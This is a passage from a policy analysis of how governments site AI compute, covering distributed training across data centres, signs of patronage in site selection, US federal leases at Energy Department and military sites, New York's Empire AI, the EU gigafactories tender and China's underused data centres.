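A 5 GW minimum would stop legislators from dividing a zone into many small projects, but it would also make each zone very valuable to win. The minimum may be unnecessary if developers can train a model across several smaller sites.

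### Does splitting a cluster waste capacity?

The most common way to split a training run across sites is to give each site a full copy of the model and part of the training data. The sites must combine their results before starting the next batch, so slow links between them leave expensive chips idle.

Epoch AI worked out what this would involve for a 10 GW training run spread across 23 American sites with spare power nearby, joined by 4,800 kilometres of fibre. Each batch would take about five seconds to process and the exchange of results no more than a quarter of a second, so the run would take at most 5 per cent longer. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of building the data centres. But each link would need 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable, and nobody has tried splitting a run across so many sites. Nvidia tested the approach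 with a large model in two data centres about 1,000 kilometres apart, and training ran at more than 96 per cent of its normal speed, according to the news site AIgazine.

Another method, DiLoCo, needs much less communication because each site trains on its own for many steps before sharing an update. Douillard (2026) reports in *Decoupled DiLoCo* that Google trained a model with 12 billion parameters (weights) across four US regions, using ordinary connections between data centres. In Google's benchmark tests, models trained with the new method averaged 64.1 per cent, compared with 64.4 per cent for conventional training.

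*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) found that its method produced models of similar quality to conventional training, at sizes of up to 9 billion parameters. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips with frequent breakdowns, the method used 88 per cent of the available computing time for useful work, compared with 58 per cent for conventional training, because a failure in one group of chips didn't stop the others. But an operator could divide the chips on a single campus in the same way, so this resilience is not a reason to build data centres far apart.

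These models are small. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth has 2 trillion parameters, more than 150 times as many as Google's test model. But *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) cites research suggesting that low-communication methods work better as models grow. Reddy (2026), in *A Link Budget for Learning*, found in simulations that training could cope with a link being down for about 2 per cent of exchanges, so the links may not need to be as reliable as normal telecoms lines. However, he measured this on a tiny model, and says it is still unclear how accurately sites must share updates late in a language model's training.

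Even a small loss of speed can be expensive. In Phillips-Robins and colleagues' model, a 5 per cent change in revenue changes the value of a 100 MW data centre by about 8.5 per cent, or $850 million. If splitting reduced all the data centre's useful work by 5 per cent, it would cost about as much as an 18-month delay, while a 1 per cent reduction would cost about as much as a three-month delay. Splitting is therefore worthwhile when it gets the chips running much sooner, which is likely if the alternative is waiting more than four years for a large grid connection. The loss would also be smaller in practice, because a data centre that spends half its time on inference would slow down only during training.

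Epoch AI expects companies to keep building the largest single campuses they can, and to link distant sites only when they run out of power. A single campus is simpler to run, needs fewer permits, and can use future training methods that may require more communication.

These results weaken the comparison with the Superconducting Super Collider, which had to be in one place. A legislature that insisted on four sites could still get one useful training machine if the sites were large, had enough power and were joined by fast links. The machine might lose a few per cent of its training capacity, far less than the 40 per cent that sat idle in the earlier example. Several sites would also be more likely to survive an attack or a regional blackout, and would have more defenders in the legislature when budgets were tight. The main drawback would be weaker security, because each site would hold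 a copy of the weights. Small machines with no fast links between them would have few of these advantages for training.

### Signs of patronage

Spreading compute out is therefore not enough to show patronage. These signs would be more informative, especially if several appeared together:

1. The government rejects sites that scored higher than the ones it chose. It may have a good reason in a single case, such as avoiding two sites on the same grid. If the exceptions keep favouring loyal or contested districts, that explanation becomes less likely.
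2. It adds sites after bargaining with legislators or regions, without any new evidence of demand. The number of sites matters less than whether the estimate of need changed first.
3. It lowers the minimum size when a favoured applicant can't meet it. Better methods of split training could justify a lower minimum, but then every applicant should get another chance to bid.
4. The chips stay idle for long periods, well below the planned level of use. Honest forecasts can also be wrong, so it is a stronger sign if the government buys more chips for an underused site while researchers elsewhere are waiting for time.
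5. It doesn't publish its scores and weights, or changes them after seeing the applications. It can keep the details of a site's defences secret and still publish the ranking.

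## What has decided the sites of government AI compute in the United States?

The Energy Department, the Air Force and the Army now offer land for AI data centres. In its last days, the Biden administration had told the Defense and Energy departments to find and lease at least three sites for data centres running on clean power, according to Hill, in *Where are the 16 data center, AI infra federal sites?* The Trump administration widened the search and set a faster timetable. The Energy Department wanted construction to begin by the end of 2025 and the first machines to be running by the end of 2027.

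### From 16 candidates to four

The Department of Energy's *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure on DOE Lands* (2025) described the 16 candidate sites and asked companies and grid operators which ones they preferred. The department planned to use the replies to decide where to invite bids first. It said it would not publish the replies or reveal which company was interested in which site.

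Companies have good reasons to want that secrecy, but the replies are also the best evidence of why the Department of Energy chose its sites. When it picked Idaho, Oak Ridge, Paducah and Savannah River in July 2025, the department said the replies had helped inform its choice, but it gave no scores. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether developers or somebody else asked for these four sites.

All four are in states that Donald Trump won in 2024. The table lists the candidates by the amount of land on offer.

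| Site | State | 2024 winner | Acres | Chosen in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savannah River | South Carolina | Trump | Part of 198,000 | Yes |
| Idaho National Laboratory | Idaho | Trump | Part of 62,000 | Yes |
| Paducah | Kentucky | Trump | Part of 3,556 | Yes |
| Portsmouth | Ohio | Trump | Part of 3,475 | No |
| Oak Ridge | Tennessee | Trump | 562 | Yes |
| Pantex | Texas | Trump | 380 | No |
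| Pacific Northwest | Washington | Harris | 295 | No |
| Argonne | Illinois | Harris | 110 | No |
| Fermilab | Illinois | Harris | 110 | No |
| Brookhaven | New York | Harris | 90 | No |
| Princeton Plasma Physics | New Jersey | Harris | Part of 88 | No |
| National Energy Technology | Pennsylvania or West Virginia | Trump | About 50 | No |
| Kansas City | Missouri | Trump | 50 | No |
| Los Alamos | New Mexico | Harris | 40 | No |
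| Sandia | New Mexico | Harris | 18 | No |
| National Renewable Energy | Colorado | Harris | 11 | No |

Of the 16 candidates, eight were in states that Trump won and eight were in states that Kamala Harris won. If the department had chosen four at random, the chance that all four would be in states Trump won would have been 8/16 × 7/15 × 6/14 × 5/13 = 1/26, or about 4 per cent.

The amount of land on offer could explain this pattern without political favoritism. The six largest offers were all in states that Trump won. If the department had required at least 300 acres, only those six would have been left, and any four of them would have produced the same political pattern, making it a certainty rather than a 1 in 26 chance.

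Available power follows the same pattern. The department described Paducah as designed for up to 3 GW and Portsmouth for 2.2 GW, while Los Alamos and the sites in New Jersey and Colorado could each offer about 100 MW. Nuclear history helps explain both differences. The government built its Cold War weapons and enrichment plants on large, mostly remote tracts with heavy power lines, and many of those places now vote Republican. Several of its research laboratories are near big cities in states that vote Democratic.

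The acreage figures are not perfectly comparable, because some cover a whole site and others only the parcel on offer. Fermilab has 6,800 acres, nearly twice as many as Paducah, but offered only 110. The department may also have shown favouritism in drawing up the list of 16 candidates, which a test that starts from that list can't detect. Hanford, a former plutonium works in Washington state, covers about 580 square miles and resembles Savannah River, but it did not appear on the list. Washington's only entry was 295 acres that the city of Richland owned near the Pacific Northwest laboratory.

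### Oak Ridge or Argonne?

Idaho, Paducah and Savannah River all have room for several large campuses. The choice of Oak Ridge is harder to explain by available land, because the department considered only about 100 of the site's 562 acres ready for early development. It later asked for proposals on two tracts, of 95 and 150 acres, and 83 acres of the larger one lie inside a national historical park, according to Pounds, in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*.

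Argonne, 23 miles from Chicago, offered 110 acres with a high-voltage line less than a mile away. The Department of Energy said the site could hold a 1,000 MW campus, with an early target of 2028 for first operations. On those figures, Argonne looks at least as good as Oak Ridge. But Argonne has homes and a forest preserve around it, while Oak Ridge can draw on the Tennessee Valley Authority's large power network and may later get a new reactor nearby. Published scores would have been more useful for this comparison than for any other.

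Oak Ridge is also in the district of Chuck Fleischmann, who chaired the House subcommittee that writes the Energy Department's budget, much as Tom Bevill did when Congress was paying for the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway. That makes Oak Ridge the natural place to start looking for the influence of committees.

That explanation now looks less likely, because Fleischmann's position did not secure a project for Oak Ridge. The department received proposals for the site but told Pounds in August 2026 that it was turning them down for now so that it could complete the leases at Paducah and Portsmouth. Its spokesman gave no other reason and did not rule out a data centre at Oak Ridge later. The office that cleans up old nuclear sites was handling all three places, so it may have lacked the staff to negotiate three huge leases at once.

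### How the developers were chosen

The department invited bids for each of the four sites between September and November 2025, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. At Paducah, it planned to judge offers on technological readiness, financing and plans for obtaining permits, according to the American Nuclear Society's *DOE seeks proposals for AI data centers at Paducah*. More than 100 companies and individuals attended a session for bidders that December, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Paducah data center presentation attracts big crowd* (2026).

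In July 2026 the Department of Energy chose the investment company Brookfield to build the Paducah campus and NextEra Energy to supply its power. The same month, the department's National Nuclear Security Administration picked Amentum for Savannah River. The data centre planned there would have a capacity of 1 GW and run first on gas and later on nuclear power, according to the agency's *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center and Energy Project* (2026).

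These competitions make it harder for an official to hand a site to a friendly company. We can learn much less from them about location, because the bidders for Savannah River were competing with each other, not with anyone who wanted to build at Argonne. Paducah's mayor, George Bray, described the local position by telling Niemeyer (2026), in *Hyperscale data center, natural gas-fired project planned for Paducah’s former nuclear plant*, that the department "is leasing the land and choosing the partners".

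Andy Barr lobbied for Paducah although he represented the area around Lexington, on the other side of Kentucky. The campus would bring few jobs to his own district, but Bloomberg Government's *Rep. Barr Declares 2026 Bid for McConnell’s Kentucky Senate Seat* (2025) reported that he had announced a run for the Senate in April 2025. He would need votes from the whole state, which gave him an electoral reason to claim credit for the campus. The department had reasons to choose Paducah even without his lobbying, since it had more land and planned power than almost any other candidate site.

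### The site that came back

The Energy Department's largest project is at a site it had passed over in July 2025. *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026) said that SB Energy, part of the Japanese group SoftBank, would build a 10 GW data centre at Portsmouth in southern Ohio. That is nearly ten times the power of New Carlisle, the largest site in operation. SB Energy plans to build 10 GW of generation to supply it.

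Portsmouth was one of the best candidates on paper from the start, with plenty of land, water and rail access, so the department's decision to leave it out in 2025 is more surprising than its later return to the site. The department seems to have returned because of money from Japan, which had promised to invest $550 billion in the United States as part of a trade deal. Of that, $33.3 billion would pay for gas-fired generation at Portsmouth.

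The selection process at Portsmouth was weaker than at the other sites. In slides from late 2025, the Department of Energy said it was "committed to a competitive process for all sites", and it described such a process when it announced the developers at Paducah and Savannah River. For Portsmouth, it described a partnership and a trade agreement and mentioned no competing offers. The energy and commerce secretaries broke ground with elected officials on the day of the announcement (Department of Energy, 2026).

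By the signs of patronage set out earlier, Portsmouth most needs explaining. The department added the site after a bargain, and Ohio was due to elect a governor and a senator that November. But the known bargain was with an ally that was bringing money, and nobody has shown that a legislator asked for the site. The company and its backers also chose to risk their own money on 10 GW, which a firm would hardly do just to please Ohio politicians. Without rival bids, it is difficult to judge whether the government got good terms for the land or gave SoftBank a favour.

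### Did the military favour Trump's states?

In October 2025 the Air Force offered about 3,100 acres at five bases for AI data centers. Losey reported in Air Force Times that it would consider only projects that needed more than 100 MW of new power and were worth at least $500 million. The U.S. Air Force's *Have questions about the solicitation for AI data centers?* listed market analysis, available infrastructure and strategic importance as the grounds for choosing the bases, but did not give their relative weights.

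The Army followed with plans for data centres at four bases. In March 2026 it conditionally chose the investment firm Carlyle to develop 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss in Texas and CyrusOne, a data centre company, to develop 1,201 acres at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, according to the U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026). It expected the Fort Bliss data centre to start operating in the 2027 financial year and the one at Dugway two years later. The Army also planned data centres at Fort Bragg in North Carolina and Fort Hood in Texas, according to Nieberg's *Army plans to host new commercial data centers* (2026).

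In November 2026 the Army offered land at nine bases, each in a different state, with proposals due by 18 January 2027. The bases were Fort Bragg and Fort Hood again, along with new sites in Alabama, Arkansas, California, Kentucky, Utah, Washington and Wisconsin (Cook, 2026, *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects*).

| Offer | Bases in states Trump won | Bases in states Harris won |
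|---|---|---|
| Air Force, October 2025 | Arnold (Tennessee), Davis-Monthan (Arizona), Robins (Georgia) | Edwards (California), McGuire-Dix-Lakehurst (New Jersey) |
| Army, first four | Fort Bliss and Fort Hood (Texas), Dugway (Utah), Fort Bragg (North Carolina) | None |
| Army, November 2026 | Fort Bragg, Fort Hood, Pine Bluff (Arkansas), Fort McCoy (Wisconsin), Fort Rucker (Alabama), Blue Grass (Kentucky), Tooele (Utah) | Lewis-McChord (Washington), Sierra (California) |

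Trump won 31 of the 50 states, so most of the bases on any list will probably be in states he won. If the Army had picked nine states at random, Trump would have won at least seven of them about a quarter of the time. The first four bases are in three states, and if those three had been picked at random, Trump would have won all of them almost as often. More than two-thirds of the Air Force's land was at Edwards, in California, which Harris won easily. None of this suggests that the services set out to reward states that voted for Trump.

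There is slightly more evidence that the offers favoured contested states. The three offers together cover 13 states, including four of the seven that both parties fought hardest over in 2024: Arizona, Georgia, North Carolina and Wisconsin. A random choice of 13 states would include four or more of the seven only about one time in 15. This overlap deserves some attention because the research on presidents found better evidence of favours to contested states than to loyal ones. But checking several patterns makes it likely that one will look unusual by chance, and Arizona, Georgia and North Carolina have a lot of military land. The timing doesn't fit either, because the Army made its largest offer a few weeks after the midterm elections, too late to win any votes in them.

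These lists also leave out any bases that had enough spare land and power but that the services never offered. Fort Bragg and Fort Hood appeared in two rounds, so being listed does not guarantee a data centre.

### Are the bases meeting a military need?

The Air Force said openly that its data centres would mainly serve commercial customers, and it neither required nor promised any military use of them. It also hoped to move the base fence where possible, so that workers could reach the data centre without passing through military security. That is convenient for the tenant, but it weakens the argument that a base is an especially safe place to keep a valuable AI model, because the developer would have to provide much of the protection itself.

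The Army's first deals would give it access to computing power in return for the land, Nieberg reported. In the November round, it would accept a power plant alone but refused to consider a data centre without one (Wilkins, 2026, *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers*). The developer must also be able to keep the base running for 14 days if the public grid fails (Udinmwen, 2026, *Washington is offering prime military land to tech developers*).

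The military needs backup power, which gives the Army a reason to choose bases with weak grid connections or important missions. But the base that most needs a power plant may suit AI developers poorly because it has poor fibre links or little water, and the best site for a data centre may already have reliable electricity. The Army would have to explain how it weighs backup power against developers' needs before anyone could judge whether it had picked the right bases.

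### Why Congress does not vote on each site

The legal basis for the military leases is section 2667 of title 10 of the US Code, which allows the services to lease out land that they want to keep but are not fully using. The tenant must pay at least fair market value, in cash or in kind. The Air Force proposed a 50-year lease at Edwards and suggested that the payments could help maintain the base's gyms and chapels. In November, the Army offered only 25 years, with a possible extension, but according to Bloomberg's *Army Taps Private Capital to Build Data Centers on Its Bases* (2026), its first two leases would also run for 50 years.

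The Energy Department uses different laws, mainly the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, but the political effect is much the same. The Constitution requires Congress to appropriate money before the government can spend it. A lease of this kind needs no construction money from the Treasury, so the agencies can choose sites without going back to Congress for each one.

Members of Congress who objected to Fort Bliss would therefore have no construction budget to vote against. They would have to pass a new law, and would need two-thirds of both chambers if the president vetoed it. The base closure law put Congress in a similar position, but an independent commission first reviewed the list of bases against published criteria, and no such commission reviews the sites chosen by the leasing agencies.

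Leasing removes some of the usual causes of waste. Legislators can't trade votes for one another's data centres if they don't vote on them. A developer that builds twice as much as it can use loses its own money, so the law of 1/n has little effect on size. But an agency could still choose a poor site, or lease a good one to a favoured company too cheaply.

Charging fair market value for federal land gives the public only limited protection against a cheap deal. If land around Fort Bliss were worth $20,000 an acre, the 1,384 acres would be worth about $28 million, roughly a twentieth of what a year's delay costs even a 100 MW data centre. If a federal site saves the developer a year, most of its value comes from the time saved, which an appraiser who looks only at nearby land prices will miss. Bidding can capture some of that value for the public, which is another reason the lack of announced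 competition at Portsmouth matters.

A smaller problem is that rent paid in kind, such as a gym or a backup generator, gives the base something that Congress would otherwise have had to fund. Commanders therefore have a reason to want a data centre even if the land has a better use, and Congress has slightly less control over defence spending.

### What has changed since the land grants?

The nearest American precedent is the nineteenth-century land grant, which Wallis and Weingast classify as taxless finance. As with land grants, politicians can say that taxpayers are paying nothing, though the Army promises only that there will be no "upfront" cost.

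This time the government is leasing land rather than giving it away for good. It collects rent, keeps the title and can require the tenant to clear the site at the end, as the Army does at Fort Bliss and Dugway. The government still carries some risk, because a bankrupt developer could leave behind a power plant that the base had come to depend on.

Congress has also lost the role it had in the railway grants, when it voted on each grant and supporters had to build a coalition. In 1850 Senator Stephen Douglas of Illinois won southern votes for a grant to the Illinois Central Railroad by extending the scheme south to Mobile, Alabama. Such a bargain spreads benefits to places that may not need them, but it happens in public and leaves a record of who supported what. The secretary who signs a lease doesn't need a coalition, and a member's request to the secretary may leave no public record unless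 the member boasts about it, as Barr did.

### What Congress tried to do in 2026

Some members of Congress have begun to ask for more control. In June 2026 the House Appropriations Committee added language to the defence spending bill for the 2027 financial year that would require scrutiny of proposed data centres on military bases (Picon, 2026, *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan*). The committee approved the bill by 34 votes to 27 and sent it to the full House.

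This committee's scrutiny is much weaker than a vote on each site, but it could still influence the services because they depend on the committee for their budgets. Members could use a review to expose a badly chosen site or to press for one in their own state or district. Which they do will depend partly on whether the services have to publish their comparisons of bases or only brief the committee in private.

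A bill from Rashida Tlaib, a Democratic representative from Michigan, would go further and ban AI data centres on all land that the federal government owns or manages, according to NOTUS's *Trump Administration Announces Another Data Center on Federal Land*. She cites pollution and energy costs. The ban would stop good sites along with bad ones. Requiring agencies to publish scores for the sites they rejected would deal with favouritism more directly.

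### New York's machine in Buffalo

Empire AI, a supercomputing centre for universities in New York state, is closer to a traditional public work because the state pays for much of it. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed it in January 2024, and the legislature agreed to fund it in that year's budget. The state would provide up to $275 million of the planned $400 million or so, and private donors would provide most of the rest. The machine is at the University at Buffalo, in Hochul's home city.

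There are good reasons to put the computer in western New York, which has hydroelectric power from Niagara Falls and much cheaper space than Manhattan. Researchers at Columbia, New York University and the other members can use it over a network, so they lose little by being hundreds of miles away. Buffalo's economy has also struggled since its steel industry declined, which makes the project easy to defend as regional policy.

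Those arguments favour upstate New York over New York City. They give less reason to choose Buffalo over Rochester, Syracuse or Albany, which also have universities and cheaper land. The National Science Foundation had 22 university teams compete before it placed its first supercomputer centres. A similar contest among upstate campuses would have made it easier to separate Buffalo's merits from the governor's attachment to it.

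Her connection to the city justifies a close look but is weak evidence by itself, since a governor from Rochester might have had an equally good case for Rochester. It counts in the project's favour that New York built one centre for several universities to share instead of buying each a smaller machine. How much researchers use the centre will be a better test. If they are queuing for time, the state probably did not build too much, and the choice of Buffalo will have harmed them very little.

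## How have the European Union, China, South Korea and Britain placed AI compute?

The European Union wants national governments to pay half of the public contribution to its AI gigafactories, and each government would rather pay for a site at home. American agencies that lease out land, by contrast, can choose sites without asking anyone else for money. The theory that legislatures spread projects out therefore fits the Union better than it fits the American leases.

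### From a few large sites to seven

Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, announced the gigafactories in February 2025. The plan was for three to five sites with 100,000 AI chips each, at a total cost of €20 billion, according to BeBeez's *European Commission receives 76 expressions of interest for AI gigafactories initiative* (2025).

By June, the Commission had received 76 expressions of interest, covering 60 possible sites in 16 member states. The respondents expected to buy at least three million chips in total, according to the European Commission's *Overwhelming response as 76 respondents express interest* (2025). The Commission did not name the respondents because they had supplied confidential business information.

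The Commission then began working with national governments to narrow the field to four or five sites, which meant merging or dropping most of the proposals. Poland wanted a joint bid with the Baltic states, according to Digital Watch's *Europe prepares formal call for AI Gigafactory projects*. Von der Leyen hinted that countries with an AI Factory, one of the EU's smaller public computing centres, might get priority. That could have helped Finland, which already had a large supercomputer and a bid led by Nokia.

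In July 2026 the European Union finally invited bids for up to seven sites in two size classes. The table combines the rules in EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) with the list of countries in Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories*.

| | Smaller class | Larger class |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | Up to 4 | Up to 3 |
| Minimum chips at the start | 25,000 | 40,000 |
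| Minimum chips after expansion | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money at the start, per project | €100 million | €200 million |
| Further EU money, per project | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |
| Main participating countries | Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, France, Poland | Germany, Greece, Italy, Portugal, Spain |

A consortium can meet these minimum sizes with fewer chips than the stated numbers, because the rules count chips in H100 equivalents and newer chips do more work than an H100. If a new chip did the work of two and a half H100s, 10,000 of them would be enough for a site in the smaller class. EuroHPC JU, the EU's supercomputing body, expects such a site to need 15 to 30 MW at first. The top of that range is about the power OpenAI reportedly used to train GPT-4.

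National governments had earlier agreed that this was too small. According to a text from the Council of the EU (2025), where those governments negotiate laws, machines with up to 25,000 advanced processors can develop only "middle-range" models. The Council wanted gigafactories to have at least three to four times as many processors as the best AI Factories. A site in the smaller class will reach that size only after it expands.

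The EU has committed €1 billion to the first phase, but the other €4 billion, meant for expansion, depends on its next long-term budget, according to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026). Bidders must commit to a plan for reaching full size, but if the EU doesn't provide the €4 billion, Europe could end up with seven sites that are each too small for the purpose that justified them.

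### Did the Union add sites to win over more countries?

The Commission increased the number of sites to seven after strong interest in the first round, according to Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*. Most of that interest came from companies and investors hoping to build the sites with public support, so it doesn't show how much computing Europeans will use. The rules let large foreign cloud companies become major customers, which Open Future takes as a sign that European demand may not be enough to make the sites viable at first.

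The budget doesn't explain the number either. Sedlák reports in *Sliby vs. realita* that the Commission originally wanted to invest €20 billion but ended up with €10 billion of public money. But Digital Watch describes the €20 billion as the total investment, of which industry would pay 66 per cent. If so, the public share was originally about €6.8 billion and has since grown.

Whichever account is right, the EU could have paid for fewer, larger sites with the same money. Its maximum contribution is €500 million for each of four smaller projects and €1 billion for each of three larger ones, or €5 billion in total. That would also cover the maximum contribution to five large projects and no smaller ones.

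Planning seven sites instead of five large ones was not obviously wasteful. The five would have at least 500,000 chips after expansion, and the seven would have at least 600,000. The EU would also pay less per chip in the smaller class, at most €6,700 compared with €10,000 in the larger one. But its compute would be less concentrated, which matters most if Europe wants to train very large models and can't link the sites with fast enough connections.

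Bargaining among countries fits the change better, and the EU's placement of sites looks much like universalism. Ten countries are listed as the main participants, so seven sites could satisfy most of them, while three to five would have left at least half without one. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) says the sites are expected to be in at least seven member states. The EU had already placed 19 AI Factories in 16 countries, along with 13 smaller "antennas", according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Gigafactories Info session* (2026).

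The evidence is still circumstantial, because nobody has shown that a government demanded an extra site in return for its support. Quartz (2026) reported that Commission Executive Vice President Henna Virkkunen called access to computing on this scale "a strategic necessity for Europe". That is a reason to build a lot of AI compute, but it doesn't explain why the Union chose seven sites instead of five. The Commission may also have wanted a class of site that countries with less money could afford.

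If so, the division between countries does not follow wealth. France, one of the Union's largest economies, is in the smaller class, while Greece and Portugal are in the larger one. The division seems to depend more on how much each government was willing to pledge than on how much computing its economy needs.

### What does a host country pay?

Private investors pay most of the cost. The EU contributes up to 17 per cent of the cost of the computing equipment, and national governments contribute at least as much. The consortium that wins the contract pays the rest, and also pays for the building and its operation. A full-size gigafactory costs at least €4 billion to €5 billion in total, according to EuroHPC JU.

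The public money buys computing time for five years from when the site opens, so the governments don't pay for a site that never works. Lockwood, who writes about supercomputers, still thinks the arrangement looks more like a subsidy to private business than a traditional public facility. He has a point, since a guaranteed customer makes it much easier to borrow. But investors would lose more than the public if nobody used the site, which gives them a reason to resist overbuilding.

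Requiring the host country to match the EU's money resembles benefit taxation, because the country that gets the site pays more than the others. Under guidance that EuroHPC JU published before the call, a government has to support a site only if it is in its own territory, even when the site belongs to a project spanning several countries, so a government whose country gets no site owes no matching money.

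The resemblance is only partial, because every member state contributes to the EU's half. A host that provides a tenth of the EU budget would pay 55 cents of each public euro spent on its gigafactory, like a district with a 50 per cent match in the ten-district example. Unlike in that example, investors also have to agree to the project.

Some hosts may pay even less. In the same guidance, EuroHPC JU explained how governments could use the EU's pandemic recovery fund for their share, and also mentioned cohesion funds, which the EU gives mainly to poorer regions. A government that did this would match EU money with other EU money, much as Alabama and Mississippi used federal highway money for their share of the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway. Italy and Spain were the largest recipients of the recovery fund, and Greece and Portugal also received a lot for the size of their economies. All four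 chose the larger class, which is a reason to check whether they used the fund this way but doesn't prove that any of them did.

National budgets also explain the delay. Bids were originally due on 12 November 2026, and the organisers first moved the deadline to 3 December. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) linked that extension to the lack of bids. But three weeks still remained, and bidders for large contracts often wait until the last few days.

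On 5 November, EuroHPC JU extended the deadline again, but only for the smaller class, to 4 February 2027, so that governments could finish their budgets and submit their financial commitments. EuroHPC JU had planned for national pledges to become binding six weeks before bids closed. If it keeps to that plan, governments have until 24 December.

The extension shows how much power the matching rule gives to national parliaments and finance ministries. It also frustrated bidders. The Czech company České Radiokomunikace needs its government's support for a gigafactory it hopes to build near Prague. Jan Kavalírek, who works on the project, told Sedlák that another unexpected delay did not look very professional.

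### Who chooses the winners?

EuroHPC JU will have technical and financial experts assess the bids. Its executive director will then rank them, and can suggest departing from the experts' ranking. The Governing Board, which includes the Commission, the participating countries and private members, will make the final choice.

EuroHPC JU said in its earlier guidance that member states would have no role in evaluation or selection. That is hard to reconcile with their seats on its board, especially as a compromise text from the Council of the EU (2025) adjusted their voting rights on gigafactories. Independent experts make it harder for governments to favour a weak bid, but governments still make the final decision.

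EuroHPC JU also changed how it talks with bidders. In draft slides from 2025, it planned for each consortium to meet the Commission, the European Investment Bank's group and interested governments. The participants would then develop promising proposals and abandon the others. Its later guidance ruled out discussing the content of future bids with individual consortia. This is fairer to outsiders, although it can't undo any advantage a company gained from earlier conversations.

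The scoring formula is public. Half of the final score comes from a bid's quality, a quarter from its scale and services, and a quarter from its price:

final score = 0.5 × quality + 0.25 × scale and services + 0.25 × price

Location has little weight in this formula. The site and its power supply each earn up to 8 of the 100 points for technical quality. Technical quality makes up 40 per cent of the quality score, which makes up half of the final score. Together, the site and its power supply are therefore worth at most 16 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 3.2 points out of 100. A bid that scores below 5 out of 8 on either is eliminated, so the rules should still exclude very poor sites. Among the sites that pass, an excellent power supply gives a bid only a small advantage.

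By the same arithmetic, a bid's effect on Europe's AI industry and research is worth up to 4 points. Here the evaluators will favour projects that benefit several countries, which gives bidders a reason to spread their projects across borders. But the evaluators will also consider skills, competitiveness and other effects, so we can't tell how many of the 4 points a consortium would gain by adding a country.

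Bidders also have a reason to promise more chips. In the smaller class, a consortium gains 10 points in its final score if it plans for 50,000 chips at the start and 100,000 after expansion, instead of the minimums of 25,000 and 75,000. It can earn those points without showing that users will need the extra chips, though the evaluators consider demand when they judge the business plan. The public contribution is capped, so investors bear most of the risk of idle chips.

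The matching rule can override the scores. EuroHPC JU can't choose a project unless its host country has committed enough money. France, for example, pledged €100 million for a project in France, according to Agence Europe. That is enough to match the EU's first payment for one project in the smaller class. Unless France commits more, a second French site would lose to a Danish one even if the Danish site scored much lower.

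The rule is public and applies to every country, so passing over better-scoring sites is better seen here as a drawback of making hosts pay than as the sign of patronage it would normally be. But the rule also spreads the sites out, because a country with several excellent locations may win only one.

The gigafactory contest is much easier to assess than the US Energy Department's choice of sites because its formula, weights and national pledges are public. The bids are confidential, but each bidder will receive a report on its evaluation. If EuroHPC JU publishes the losing bids' scores, outsiders will be able to see whether the board followed the ranking and how often a lack of national money changed the result.

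### China's empty data centres

China's governments have the most experience of building AI compute before knowing who would use it. In 2022 the central government launched "Eastern Data, Western Compute", a plan to move computing from the crowded coast to inland regions with more land and cheaper electricity. Planners chose eight hubs containing ten clusters of data centres. Four of the clusters are close to the large eastern cities, although the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, describes all ten as western. The four eastern clusters are meant for work that needs a quick response, while the inland ones can handle storage, training and other work that can wait.

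The basic idea is sound. Much AI work can run far from its users, and the plan is meant to concentrate data centres in a few places instead of giving one to every province. In December 2023 the government said that the hubs should account for more than 60 per cent of the country's new computing capacity by the end of 2025.

Many local governments built data centres anyway. They had lost income from land sales when the property market slumped, and AI data centres offered construction work and a modern project to show Beijing. Officials also had personal reasons to build. Hongbin Li and Li-An Zhou found in 2005 that provincial leaders were more likely to win promotion when their provinces' economies grew faster. Later researchers have questioned how much growth matters compared with political connections. Even so, an official who expects to move on in a few years has little reason to worry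 about whether a data centre will be well used a decade later.

This differs from patronage in a democracy because the officials are trying to impress their superiors rather than win votes. As with patronage, though, the place that benefits doesn't bear the full cost. A city gets the construction work and its leaders get the credit, while much of the cost falls on state banks, higher levels of government that provide subsidies, and future officials.

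Caiwei Chen reported in *MIT Technology Review* in March 2025 that companies and local governments in China had announced more than 500 data centre projects in 2023 and 2024. She cited Chinese media reports that up to 80 per cent of the new computing resources were unused. In July 2025 Reuters reported that data centres in western China were using only about 20 to 30 per cent of their capacity.

Those figures come from media reports and industry insiders, not an official count, and they may measure different things, since a centre can rent out most of its chips to customers who rarely run them. But even 30 per cent is far below the 70 per cent that Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume for a commercial data centre. If only a quarter of the chips were busy, each chip in use would cost about $45,600 a year at the American prices used earlier, almost three times as much as at 70 per cent.

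The Atlantic Council compares the clusters' estimated cost of 400 billion yuan a year with a turnover of 150 billion yuan in 2021. This doesn't show that the finished clusters are losing money, because the government didn't launch the plan until 2022. The think tank also reports high vacancy rates and falling prices, which are better signs of too much supply.

Local enthusiasm was one of several causes. Chen found that some developers had little experience and built centres badly suited to AI work. Demand also shifted from training to inference, which made distant sites less attractive for services that need fast replies. Some developers seem to have cared more about cheap land and subsidised electricity than about computing. A careful forecaster might have missed the change in demand, but should have noticed that hundreds of places were preparing to serve the same customers.

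The Chinese government responded by trying to stop weak projects and find users for the finished ones. Reuters counted more than 100 cancellations in the 18 months to July 2025, compared with 11 in all of 2023. China's main planning agency began a national review of data centres, and the government started work on a network, targeted for 2028, that would let centres sell spare capacity to customers elsewhere. In July 2025, Xi Jinping asked whether every province needed to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles.

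A shared network should help centres with modern chips and good connections, but it won't help those that are full of old chips or badly designed. AI use has grown quickly since those figures came out, so some of the idle capacity may now be in use. Even so, a chip with a four-year life that sat idle for two years has lost half its value.

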